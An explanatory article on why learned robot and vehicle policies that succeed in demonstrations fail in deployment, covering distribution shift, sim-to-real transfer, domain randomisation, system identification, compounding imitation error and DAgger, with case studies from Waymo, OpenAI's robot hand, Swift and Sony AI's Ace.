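# From demonstration to deployment: why learned robots and vehicles fail in the open world

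## What separates a demonstration from a deployment?

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. Learned robots and vehicles instead use a function, fitted to data by a computer, that turns sensor readings into the machine's next movement. Some of these machines now drive paying passengers through American cities and pick goods in Amazon's warehouses. Others load dishwashers or cook shrimp in company videos but do little of this work regularly for customers. Such a video or stage show is a demonstration, in which the makers choose the conditions. In a deployment, the machine does real work day after day under conditions its makers only partly control. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes the same contrast as one between capability and reliability.

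### Policies and how engineers train them

A two-armed laundry-folding robot and a driverless taxi each use a learned function, called a policy, to turn sensor data into actions. The robot's policy receives camera images and joint positions, and outputs small movements of the arms and grippers many times a second. The taxi's policy receives data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Real taxis split this job among several programs, some learned and some written by hand, but together these programs still turn sensor data into driving commands.

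One way to get a policy is imitation learning. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control through the whole job hundreds of times, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The computer then adjusts the policy until its outputs match the person's in the recorded situations, which are called example trajectories. Imitation learning was used for driving as early as 1990, when Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer a van in under five minutes from a human driver's responses. The recordings cover only situations the person encountered, and a policy that drifts a little off the recorded path can drift further with each step.

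Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy starts by acting more or less at random, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and the computer shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. The laundry robot might get a point for each square fold, and the taxi might get points for progress and a heavy penalty for a collision. Training takes an enormous number of attempts, and learning from collisions in a real car would be dangerous, so engineers usually run the attempts in a simulator, a program that computes what the sensors would register and how objects would move.

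Researchers describe the set-up by its observation (what the policy receives), its action, its transition (how the world changes in response) and its reward. A simulator can get any of these wrong, and the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real machine is called the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents in general and argues that many of their failures in real use are the same problem.

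A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text and answers in text. Given a picture from the taxi's front camera, it might produce the sentence "a cyclist ahead is about to turn left", which is useful but does not steer the car. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements instead. Given camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", it returns arm motions. Many VLAs start as VLMs. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a large pretrained model of some kind. For the best results, they still train it further on recordings of the particular task.

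### Distribution shift and the operating domain

Write *s* for a situation: one towel, crumpled in one way, under one lamp. Training presents each situation with some probability *p*<sub>train</sub>(*s*), and daily use presents it with some probability *p*<sub>use</sub>(*s*). Distribution shift means that the two differ. If *q*(*s*) is the policy's chance of succeeding in situation *s*, its success rate in use is

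Σ *p*<sub>use</sub>(*s*) × *q*(*s*),

added up over all situations. A laboratory test has the same formula with the laboratory's own probabilities in it.

Suppose the robot folds 98 percent of towels that start flat and 50 percent of those that start tangled. Its measured success rate will be 98 percent in a laboratory where every towel starts flat, but about 88 percent in a laundry where one towel in five comes out of the dryer tangled. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because the mix of towels changed while the policy stayed the same.

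That case is relatively mild, because the robot's training included some tangled towels. Situations that were almost absent from training, such as snow for a taxi whose data all come from Arizona, are worse because nobody knows *q*(*s*) for them. Open roads and private homes have a long tail of such situations. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that robots and vehicles encounter them often.

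One response is to keep the machine away from them. The operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and situations in which a system is allowed to run. Restricting the system to this domain sets the probability of everything outside it to zero in the formula, but it also means turning down any work there. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, limited its first public driverless service to about 50 square miles in the suburbs of Phoenix, according to The Robot Report.

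The boundary of a robot's operating domain is harder to draw indoors. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando gives the example of a hospital delivery robot that cannot do its job when the elevators are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine, even though it is still well inside its map. Ando would therefore count workflow rules, network quality and the limits of the model itself as part of the domain.

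### What viewers of a demonstration cannot see

Charlie Kemp, a Georgia Tech roboticist who was also chief technology officer of Hello Robot, gave a class a list of what he called the dirty secrets of robot videos (Kemp 2023, *Lightning Talk 2*). The list includes how many takes failed, whether the video is a single take, whether someone sped it up, how carefully the makers controlled the surroundings and how people helped.

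A demonstration can be filmed repeatedly until the robot makes no mistakes. A robot that succeeds on 95 percent of items will get through ten in a row on about six attempts in ten, so a flawless clip takes an afternoon at most. Between attempts, someone resets the scene, putting the towel back where it started. In a home, the customer has to do this.

The choice of objects can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Rivière and Denain looked at a Berkeley robot that appears to assemble an IKEA shelf. It handled one type of plank, a human did all the screwing, and the last plank had handles made for the purpose. Speeding up the video can have a similar effect, but this is easier to check when the makers disclose the playback speed. Clips of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times real speed.

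A demonstration may also rely on human help, sometimes for everything the robot does. The robotics site Hizook pointed out that a person remotely operated Stanford's PR1 robot throughout a well-known video. In June 2026, Dipam Patel of Purdue University was still advising readers of Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* to assume that a robot has a remote operator unless its makers explicitly deny it.

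In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. The Tesla engineer Ashok Elluswamy later testified that the car followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping and that drivers had taken over during test runs (Claims Journal, 2023, from a Reuters story). A test car also hit a fence in the company's parking lot while trying to park with no driver. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what was possible to build, and it was reasonable evidence of that. But Elon Musk's tweet at the time, "Tesla drives itself", could be read as a claim that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves.

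Demonstrations still have some value. An uncut video at least lets viewers count the robot's failures. Kemp's company published full uncut videos of its robot's main tasks, and the robot maker Figure has shown an uncut hour of a humanoid handling parcels.

### One success rate, two meanings

Figure gave its parcel robot's accuracy as 95 percent, and viewers of the hour-long demonstration saw it occasionally fumble and recover. At that accuracy, a robot doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about 50 times a day. In a laboratory, a researcher is there to deal with each failure and learn from it, but in a warehouse someone has to notice the problem, walk over and fix it, and doing that 50 times a day is a fair part of a person's job. Whether this is tolerable depends on the task. A parcel that lands label down can go round again, but a robotic taxi that misjudges a gap in traffic may crash.

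Robot research has mostly reported a simpler number, the success rate. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, observes that researchers evaluate many of these models mainly by whether the robot eventually succeeds. That rate can include successes that came after many retries, and it leaves out the engineering that each new robot body needed first.

Ando proposes separating capability evidence from deployment evidence. Capability evidence covers whether a policy can do a task under specified conditions. Deployment evidence covers what a site manager would ask about, including set-up time, how often and for how long people intervene, how the system recovers, and whether earlier safety tests still hold after a software update. Ando's scoring formula sets minimum thresholds for safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the operating boundary. A system that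 falls below any of these thresholds is rated not ready, however good its task scores.

Ando is especially concerned with unreported labour, such as the engineer who restarts the robot or the operator who rewords an instruction until it works. A paper can truthfully report few collisions even if its robot depended on both. He proposes attaching a short card to each study that gives these figures or states "not measured". He has no field data to support the proposal yet, but he does say how it could be tested. Systems that score well on readiness at the start of a pilot should need fewer interventions later, and if they do not, the measures are wrong.

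The distinction also applies to a set of tasks that the roboticist in the Scientific American interview thought would defeat robots without a sense of touch. He devised the set, which included using a key and spreading peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both within months using cameras alone, and he concedes that he "wildly underestimated" the method. This is strong evidence of capability, but Rivière and Denain put the average success rate across the company's attempts at these tasks at about 52 percent.

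### The drive across America in 1995

On July 23, 1995, Dean Pomerleau, who had built ALVINN, and the doctoral student Todd Jochem left Pittsburgh for San Diego in a computer-steered Pontiac minivan. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that the computer steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), which includes Jochem's recollections, gives a more exact count of 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. The vehicle and software cost under $20,000.

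The steering program, RALPH, sampled the camera image, worked out how the road curved and how far the van sat from the centre of its lane, and combined the two into a steering command (Pomerleau, 1995, *RALPH*). It could use lane markings, road edges or even ruts and discoloured strips of asphalt. RALPH was not a learned policy like ALVINN, which Pomerleau had abandoned a few months earlier because its training speed and performance were limited.

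RALPH only steered. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes in a parenthesis that the researchers handled the throttle and brake. Later accounts tend to omit this detail; Roos, writing for History.com, describes more than 98 percent of the trip as "fully autonomous". The researchers also steered for the remaining 52 miles, on stretches that included new paving without lane markings and places with low sun or shadows. Without a driver, the trip could have ended at the first such stretch. Pomerleau and Jochem knew this. They had tested RALPH mostly on local roads, and they crossed the country partly to find kinds of road it had not yet been tested on.

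Two years later the same group took part in a much larger demonstration on a San Diego freeway, where cars and city buses steered, braked and changed lanes automatically. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997) acknowledge in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* that they designed the scenario so that lane changes would happen when expected, simulated the traffic that forced one car to stop, and kept safety drivers who could overpower the controls. Each vehicle had 22 dress rehearsals. Observers widely regarded the event as an outstanding success, but the US Department of Transportation then turned to driver-warning devices and cut back the work on full automation. Money and priorities stopped the move to deployment before technical problems could.

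In 1995, the Carnegie Mellon team predicted fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, the supplier Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles across the United States. Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, reported that the car steered itself 99 percent of the time, with people taking over in places such as a construction zone. That share was less than one percentage point higher than in 1995, although the cars had improved far more than that. The share of a trip that a car drives itself with a person ready to help is a poor measure of how close it is to driving without one.

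Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on October 8, 2020, a little over 25 years after the minivan left Pittsburgh (Waymo, 2020). It had given limited driverless rides to paying customers during the previous year. No human driver controlled these cars, either on board or remotely, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). Pomerleau had estimated in 2015 that it would take five or ten more years, and the service opened in one set of suburbs after five.

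### Where robots stood in February 2026

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks on a five-level scale from research to routine commercial use. They based each grade on the best available robot of any shape.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments shown; core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
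| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out trash |
| Validated in lab | Most abilities shown with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
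| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value, meeting the field's safety and quality standards | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater navigation |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven object-handling tasks to do so. By this grading, none of the six household tasks had left the laboratory, although commercial laundries already used robots on uniform towels. The general finding is that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review published two months later, is more optimistic and describes a shift towards generalist robots capable of operating in open-world environments. That is a fair account of where research is heading, but the Epoch grades fit the evidence better on what customers could buy, because most of the demonstrations behind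 those grades involved robots trained for one task in one setting and did not test whether the skill carried over to new objects or rooms.

The grades are still judgements based on public material, much of it supplied by the companies. The reliability figure for warehouse picking, over 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent, comes from interviews with roboticists. The high figure for underwater vehicles was inferred from years of commercial use, because no published reliability figures were found.

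They attribute navigation's lead mostly to physical differences. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without causing a problem, but a gripper with the same error will miss the glass it is reaching for. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and navigation skills trained in simulation transfer to real robots more reliably than manipulation skills do.

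## Why do skills learned in simulation fail on real machines?

Simulators have to run fast enough for the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, so their makers simplify the robot's body, motors, sensors and surroundings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how much the simulated world differs from the real one from how much a policy's score differs between them. Users notice the lower score, but the drop can be small even when the simulator is crude. For example, a robot that walks carefully enough will cross a real floor whose friction differs from the simulated floor's.

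### What simulators get wrong

When a gripper closes on a mug, its finger pads flatten, and the mug may stick, slip or come loose from one moment to the next. Simulators usually reduce this to contact at single points with a simplified friction rule, or to an imaginary spring between the two surfaces. MuJoCo, the simulator OpenAI used for the robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), lets solid shapes sink slightly into each other under force. Because of such simplifications, a grasp that holds in the simulator can slip in the laboratory. Friction also changes with speed and wear, so a single measurement is not enough to model it.

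Motors cause a different kind of error. Many simulated motors deliver the requested torque instantly, but real ones take time to respond, have play in their gears and run firmware that may filter or cap commands without the user's knowledge. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot accelerating hard, when it needs the most torque, gets less than the simulator predicted. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, measured the effect of delay on Sony AI's robot, Ace. The delay was under 6 milliseconds, but at top speed the racket was up to 12.8 centimetres behind its commanded position. A table tennis ball is 4 centimetres wide, so a policy trained without the delay could miss it.

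Simulated sensor readings are usually too clean. Engineers often add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but real errors have patterns. Depth cameras, for example, lose data along the edges of objects. Rendered pictures may leave out lens flare and the distortion that a camera's shutter causes during fast motion, and their textures are often too simple. A network trained on such pictures can learn to depend on visual details that no real camera reproduces. Many engineers therefore use depth readings instead of colour images, which leaves less to render.

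Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because most robot simulators treat every body as perfectly rigid. A towel or a cable can bend in countless ways, and computing its motion accurately is slow. The robot's own frame also flexes a little under load.

### Why reinforcement learning makes the errors worse

Write *J*<sub>sim</sub>(*π*) for the score that a policy *π* earns in the simulator and *J*<sub>real</sub>(*π*) for its score on the real machine. Then

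*J*<sub>sim</sub>(*π*) = *J*<sub>real</sub>(*π*) + *e*(*π*),

where *e*(*π*) is the amount by which the simulator overrates that policy. Training searches for the highest *J*<sub>sim</sub>. It can get there through real skill or through a large *e*, and nothing in the simulated score distinguishes the two.

If 1,000 ways of walking work equally well in reality and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, the one with the best simulated score is the one the simulator overrates most. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 1,000 variations, so it can find errors that are small or rare. A hand-written controller is subject to the same errors, but nobody has searched millions of movements for the ones that benefit from them. Example trajectories recorded on a real robot also have the advantage of having worked at least once.

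*AGILE* (2026) reports this problem in moving five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing, from simulation to hardware. Some policies produced motions too aggressive for real motors to follow. Part of the remedy was to penalise such motions during training, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe penalties on large or abrupt actions as common practice. However, engineers have to know how a policy exploits the simulator before they can write a penalty against it. Reinforcement learning on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors but allows far fewer attempts.

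### Measuring the machine

The most direct remedy is system identification, or adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. Engineers send the robot known commands, record how it moves, and fit quantities such as mass, friction and delay. They then check the fitted model on recordings they didn't use for fitting.

For Ace, Mukai and colleagues began by modelling each joint separately with an equation of the form

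d*x*/d*t* = *A x*(*t*) + *B u*(*t* − *τ*) + noise,

where *x* is the state of the joint, *u* is the commanded position and *τ* is the delay. They refined this into a simpler model and searched for the best delay in whole milliseconds. The answers ran from 0 to 3 milliseconds depending on the joint. They then compared the models with about 62 seconds of strokes recorded against a human player. From the average joint errors they estimated that the racket's predicted position would be off by 0.056 centimetres, well inside their target of 0.4. Policies trained in the simulator with these models went straight into matches.

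Ace is a favourable case because it is a purpose-built machine with precise sensors on every joint. Measurements often fit more than one explanation. If a robot pushes a block and the block resists, the cause could be high mass, high friction or both, and a simulator with the wrong combination will mispredict what happens when the robot lifts the block. The simulator may also use the wrong kind of model. If it treats a towel as a rigid object, no choice of parameters will make the towel fold.

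A simulator that matches a robot well can also stop matching it over time. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, and the policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row. When OpenAI reran the policy in 2019, after changes to the hardware and the simulator, it averaged 4.0.

### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation gives up on finding one correct simulator. Engineers collect the uncertain quantities (friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on) into a list of parameters *λ*, and draw new values from a distribution *P* for each training attempt. The policy then maximises its average score over all of them:

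*J*(*π*) = E<sub>*λ*∼*P*</sub> [ E<sub>*π*,*λ*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ) ].

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner average covers chance events within one simulated world, and the outer average covers the different worlds. A trick that works only at one friction value earns little reward on average, because most attempts use another value. If the real machine falls within the range of simulated worlds, it is one more variation like those the policy trained on.

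Training a robot on varied simulated conditions makes it more cautious. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room quickly and 6 for crossing it slowly, and loses 10 if it falls. When it walks fast, it never falls on a dry floor but always falls on a wet one. A robot trained only on dry floors learns to walk fast. If half the simulated floors are wet, fast walking averages 0 points and slow walking averages 6, so the robot learns to walk slowly everywhere. It then earns 4 fewer points on every dry floor than it would by walking fast. Training on a wider range of conditions protects against more surprises but generally makes the robot slower.

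Choosing the ranges by hand is also slow. For its 2019 work, OpenAI automated the choice. Training started in a single simulated world with values measured from the real hand. A program then repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

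OpenAI compared the resulting policies on the block task in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones per policy. A perfect trial had 50 successes.

| Training | Average successes, simulated | Average successes, real |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, about 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, about 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first policy beat the second in simulation but did far worse on the real hand. It had an advantage in the simulated test because the test used the same manually chosen ranges it had trained on. Selecting a policy by that test would have meant picking the wrong one, and simulated benchmarks for VLAs carry a similar risk.

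Randomising the training images made an even bigger difference. When OpenAI trained a network to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube from rendered images without randomisation, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real photographs. When the lighting, materials and camera positions varied, the error was about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real photographs.

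For the Rubik's cube, the hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. OpenAI then tested the best policy in ten real trials with a fixed sequence of moves. It completed the equivalent of a solution with 15 face rotations in six trials and a solution with 26 in two. Almost no scramble needs 26 rotations, so two successes in ten is close to a worst case. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When cameras supplied that information instead, the same policy completed 15 rotations in two trials out of ten and 26 in none.

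### Adapting while the robot runs

In online adaptation, the policy estimates the conditions around it and changes its behaviour to suit. For example, a robot that could tell a wet floor from a dry one would not have to walk slowly on both. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a well-known version called rapid motor adaptation. During training, the simulator can supply facts that a real robot cannot sense directly, such as the exact friction. A network learns to condense the relevant facts into a short code and to infer that code from the robot's movements, and the policy learns to act on the code. On the real robot, the inferred code replaces the missing facts.

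OpenAI's hand learned something similar without a separate part for it, because its policy had a memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, its flips of the cube sped up to about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When researchers wiped the memory partway through, the hand slowed down again for a while. They could also tell from the memory, with over 80 percent accuracy, whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. After they disabled a joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell.

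All those measurements come from simulation. The researchers also tested the real hand with a rubber glove on, with fingers tied, and with a plush giraffe poking the cube. The policy still managed several moves each time, but they did not count successes. Adaptation also takes time, and the hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, so adaptation is of little benefit to a robot that has to act correctly on first contact.

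### Correcting the simulator with real flights

Randomising a drone's physical properties in simulation can make its controller too cautious for racing. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore did not randomise those of their drone, Swift. They kept a detailed simulator and learned its errors from real flights. In general form, the corrected prediction for situation *s* and action *a* is *f*(*s*, *a*) + *g*(*s*, *a*), where *f* is the simulator's prediction and *g* is a correction fitted to real data.

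The researchers first trained a policy in simulation, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The policy then flew the real track while an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact position. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total, gave enough data for the corrections. Errors in the predicted acceleration were largely repeatable, so the program estimated each one from the five most similar recorded moments. Errors in the drone's own estimate of its position were more random, so the researchers used a statistical model that could generate many plausible patterns of drift. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further. Repeating the process brought almost no further gain.

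Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much the corrections mattered by comparing Swift with other methods in simulation. Every method finished the track under idealised conditions. With realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, Swift still finished, but neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a conventional planner completed a single lap. The team concede that this was not entirely fair, since only Swift had the real data. When they gave every method the same model of the sensor errors, all improved, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably. They did not repeat this comparison with real drones.

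Swift won 15 of 25 real-world races against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It beat Alex Vanover in five of nine races, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and two from flying more slowly.

Swift's policy received no information about the other drone, so better aerodynamics would not have prevented its collisions with opponents. It flew for the fastest expected time even when it was well ahead, whereas a human pilot with a lead can slow down and take less risk. It also had not trained to recover from a crash, and it could fail if a change in lighting made the track look different to its cameras than it had in training. Swift's results are strong evidence that learned control can match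 experts at the limits of a machine, but only on a track its makers had measured.

### Recent results in walking and sport

Figure uses simulation to train System 0, the controller that keeps its humanoid upright. *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0 as a fairly small network that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It learned to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement across over 200,000 parallel simulations with extensive domain randomisation. Figure reports that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and transferred directly to real robots. In one continuous four-minute run, a robot walked around a kitchen, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, and closed a drawer with its hip. Separate networks above System 0 interpret the scene and choose the movements of the limbs and fingers, and Figure does not claim that these learned only in simulation.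 It also gives no success rate for any part of the system, so the run is little evidence of how often the robot falls.

In a more informative experiment, researchers deliberately made a humanoid differ from its simulated model. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ways of training a robot called TOCABI to walk. All three worked in the laboratory, even on uneven and slippery floors. The researchers then altered the hardware and sent the robot over rough ground. Ordinary domain randomisation covers only the errors that its list of parameters can describe, and every policy trained with it fell. Policies from an older method that injects random forces had mixed results. All the policies trained with the new method, which disturbs the torque at each joint, got across.

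In sport, Ace improved quickly. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against strong amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won at least one match against seven of eight ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine. Some of these matches were internal, with no outside umpires. Four opponents played with umpires present. Ace won every match against two of them, Miyuu Kihara and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, half of its matches against Igarashi and a third against Ryuzaki.

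Sony AI made several changes between the two sets of matches, including larger networks and stronger motors, so no single change explains the improvement. It refitted the simulator's models of how the ball flies and bounces, using data from real matches. It also varied the ball toss in simulation, where Ace finds its serves. Engineers had to discard serves that failed on the real robot, and far fewer failed after this change.

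The humanoid robot in *HITTER* (2025) kept up table tennis rallies of up to 106 shots with people. A conventional program predicted the ball's path, and a controller trained with reinforcement learning moved the robot's body.

### Why walking transferred better than handling

Walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. The ground varies mainly in height, slope and grip, all of which randomisation can cover. As in navigation, small errors are usually harmless, because the next step can correct a misplaced foot. Walking also needs little or no vision. System 0, for example, receives only joint positions and the body's motion. Handling, by contrast, involves objects that the engineers have never measured and that the robot generally has to find with cameras. Aljalbout and colleagues single out errors in simulated contact as especially harmful to handling.

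The TOCABI falls fit this account, since the altered robot no longer had the body its policies were trained for. Ace fits it too. Hitting a spinning ball requires very precise contact, but every match uses the same kind of ball, table and racket, and Sony AI had plenty of data on all three.

OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand fits this pattern less well. Turning a cube in the fingers involves constant, complicated contact, and OpenAI made only a rough attempt to match the simulated cube's physics to the real one, yet the policy transferred well enough to finish some long sequences. When cameras replaced the cube's built-in sensors, success on the shorter sequence fell from six trials in ten to two, even though the physics of contact hadn't changed.

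*FetchMan* (2026) gives stronger evidence that vision is part of the problem. Its humanoid learned entirely in simulation to walk to an object and grasp it, and succeeded in 73.3 percent of real trials. The researchers also varied one component at a time in a reference version of the system. With one pretrained image-processing network, the policy succeeded in 67 percent of simulated trials. With another, it succeeded in 42 percent of simulated trials and none of the real trials of the full task. The policy also failed every real trial of the full task when it specified absolute joint targets instead of small adjustments. Neither change altered how the simulator computed contact.

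*MolmoB0T* (2026) is the hardest case for the simple account, because its robot arms handled ordinary objects and training in simulation worked better than training on real recordings. The researchers tested each policy in 120 real pick-and-place trials across four settings at two institutions. One simulation-trained policy did significantly better than a policy with exactly the same architecture trained on a large collection of real recordings, so the difference came from the training data. In pick-and-place tasks, a firm grip can make up for a poor estimate of friction, so the result may not extend to inserting cables or folding towels.

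Other results for handling objects are much lower. A robot arm in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained on about 800 simulated examples per task and averaged a 35 percent success rate over ten real trials per task. It still did better than policies trained on 10 or 50 real examples, but those policies used a different architecture.

The simulator is not to blame for every failure in such trials. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained the same humanoid model on either 100 simulated or 100 real examples, and it succeeded in 43.3 and 46.7 percent of real-world trials, respectively. At that size, replacing simulated examples with real ones would have helped very little. With 800 simulated examples, the robot succeeded in 69 percent of trials in which the researchers had moved its starting point, the table or the objects, against 23 percent with the 100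 real ones. The comparison was unequal, because the larger set had eight times as many examples and covered more arrangements. But simulated examples are easy to produce in large numbers, and in these trials the extra variety helped more than the perfect physics of real examples.

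## Why do small errors grow when a robot acts on its own output?

Recordings made on a real robot contain no simulator errors, but a policy that imitates them can still fail because of its own small mistakes. A robot's mistake changes what its cameras will show next, whereas a program that sorts photographs can mislabel one without affecting how it labels the next.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of a car whose policy learned from a person driving down the middle of the road. Eventually the policy steers a little differently from the person. The car moves off centre, and the camera shows the road from a position that hardly appears in the example trajectories. The policy is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar image, so the car drifts towards the edge, where the images are even less familiar. Similarly, if a laundry robot grips a towel two centimetres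 from the corner, the towel may hang in a way that no example trajectory included.

Researchers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift caused by the machine's own actions, so it can happen even on the road where the recordings were made.

### Growth with the square of the task's length

Suppose a policy learns to drive a car by imitating an expert, which may be a person or another program. The drive takes *T* steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, with a cost of 1 for any step the car spends off the road. Let *ε* be the share of steps on the expert's own trajectories at which the policy would choose a different action. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that, for a given *ε*, the policy's extra cost compared with the expert can grow with the square of *T*.

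To see why, write *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> for the chance of a mistake at step *t* of an expert trajectory. These chances average *ε*, so they add up to *Tε*. Until its first mistake, the policy is on a path that the expert would also have taken, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *ε*<sub>*t*</sub>. At worst, that mistake spoils step *t* and every later step, *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. Therefore

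extra cost ≤ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> (*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε*.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the policy makes a mistake in at most about one run in ten, but the bound allows an average of 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 bad steps per run. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong from start to finish. If the risk is the same at every step, the average is about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

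Errors do grow this fast on some problems, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. But the derivation assumes that the policy never recovers from a mistake, and on many tasks, such as crossing a room, it usually does.

### DAgger: labelling the policy's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a much better bound for a policy whose error rate is *ε* in the situations its own actions lead to. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert controls the whole run at first, and the policy then takes over one step at a time, beginning with the first step. Each handover adds at most *u* times the chance of a mistake at that step. After all *T* handovers, the policy controls the whole run,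 and the extra cost is at most *uTε*.

In the 100-step example, this bound is 0.1 bad steps if *u* is 1, and 0.5 if recovering from a mistake can take the expert five steps. If even the expert can't recover, as when the robot has dropped a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound rises back to 10.

The two bounds use different error rates. A low error rate on the expert's trajectories is relatively easy to get, because those are the training data. To get a low error rate in its own situations, the policy needs examples of what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues' method for collecting them, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

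1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert state the right action for each of these situations. The machine does not carry out these actions during the run.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

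In early rounds the expert can also control some of the steps. Otherwise a poor policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uTε*<sub>*N*</sub> plus a constant that does not grow with *T*. *ε*<sub>*N*</sub> is the error rate of the best single policy on everything collected over *N* rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. In a small example, the constant could be larger than 0.1, but further rounds shrink it. If no policy of the chosen type can handle both normal driving and recovery from the edge of the road, *ε*<sub>*N*</sub> will stay high.

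Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space. The policy was a simple linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. Bagnell reports that it failed three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen.

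In Super Mario Bros., the imitating policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those situations and the policies learned to get out. They travelled about 3,000 units on average, on stages roughly 4,250 units long.

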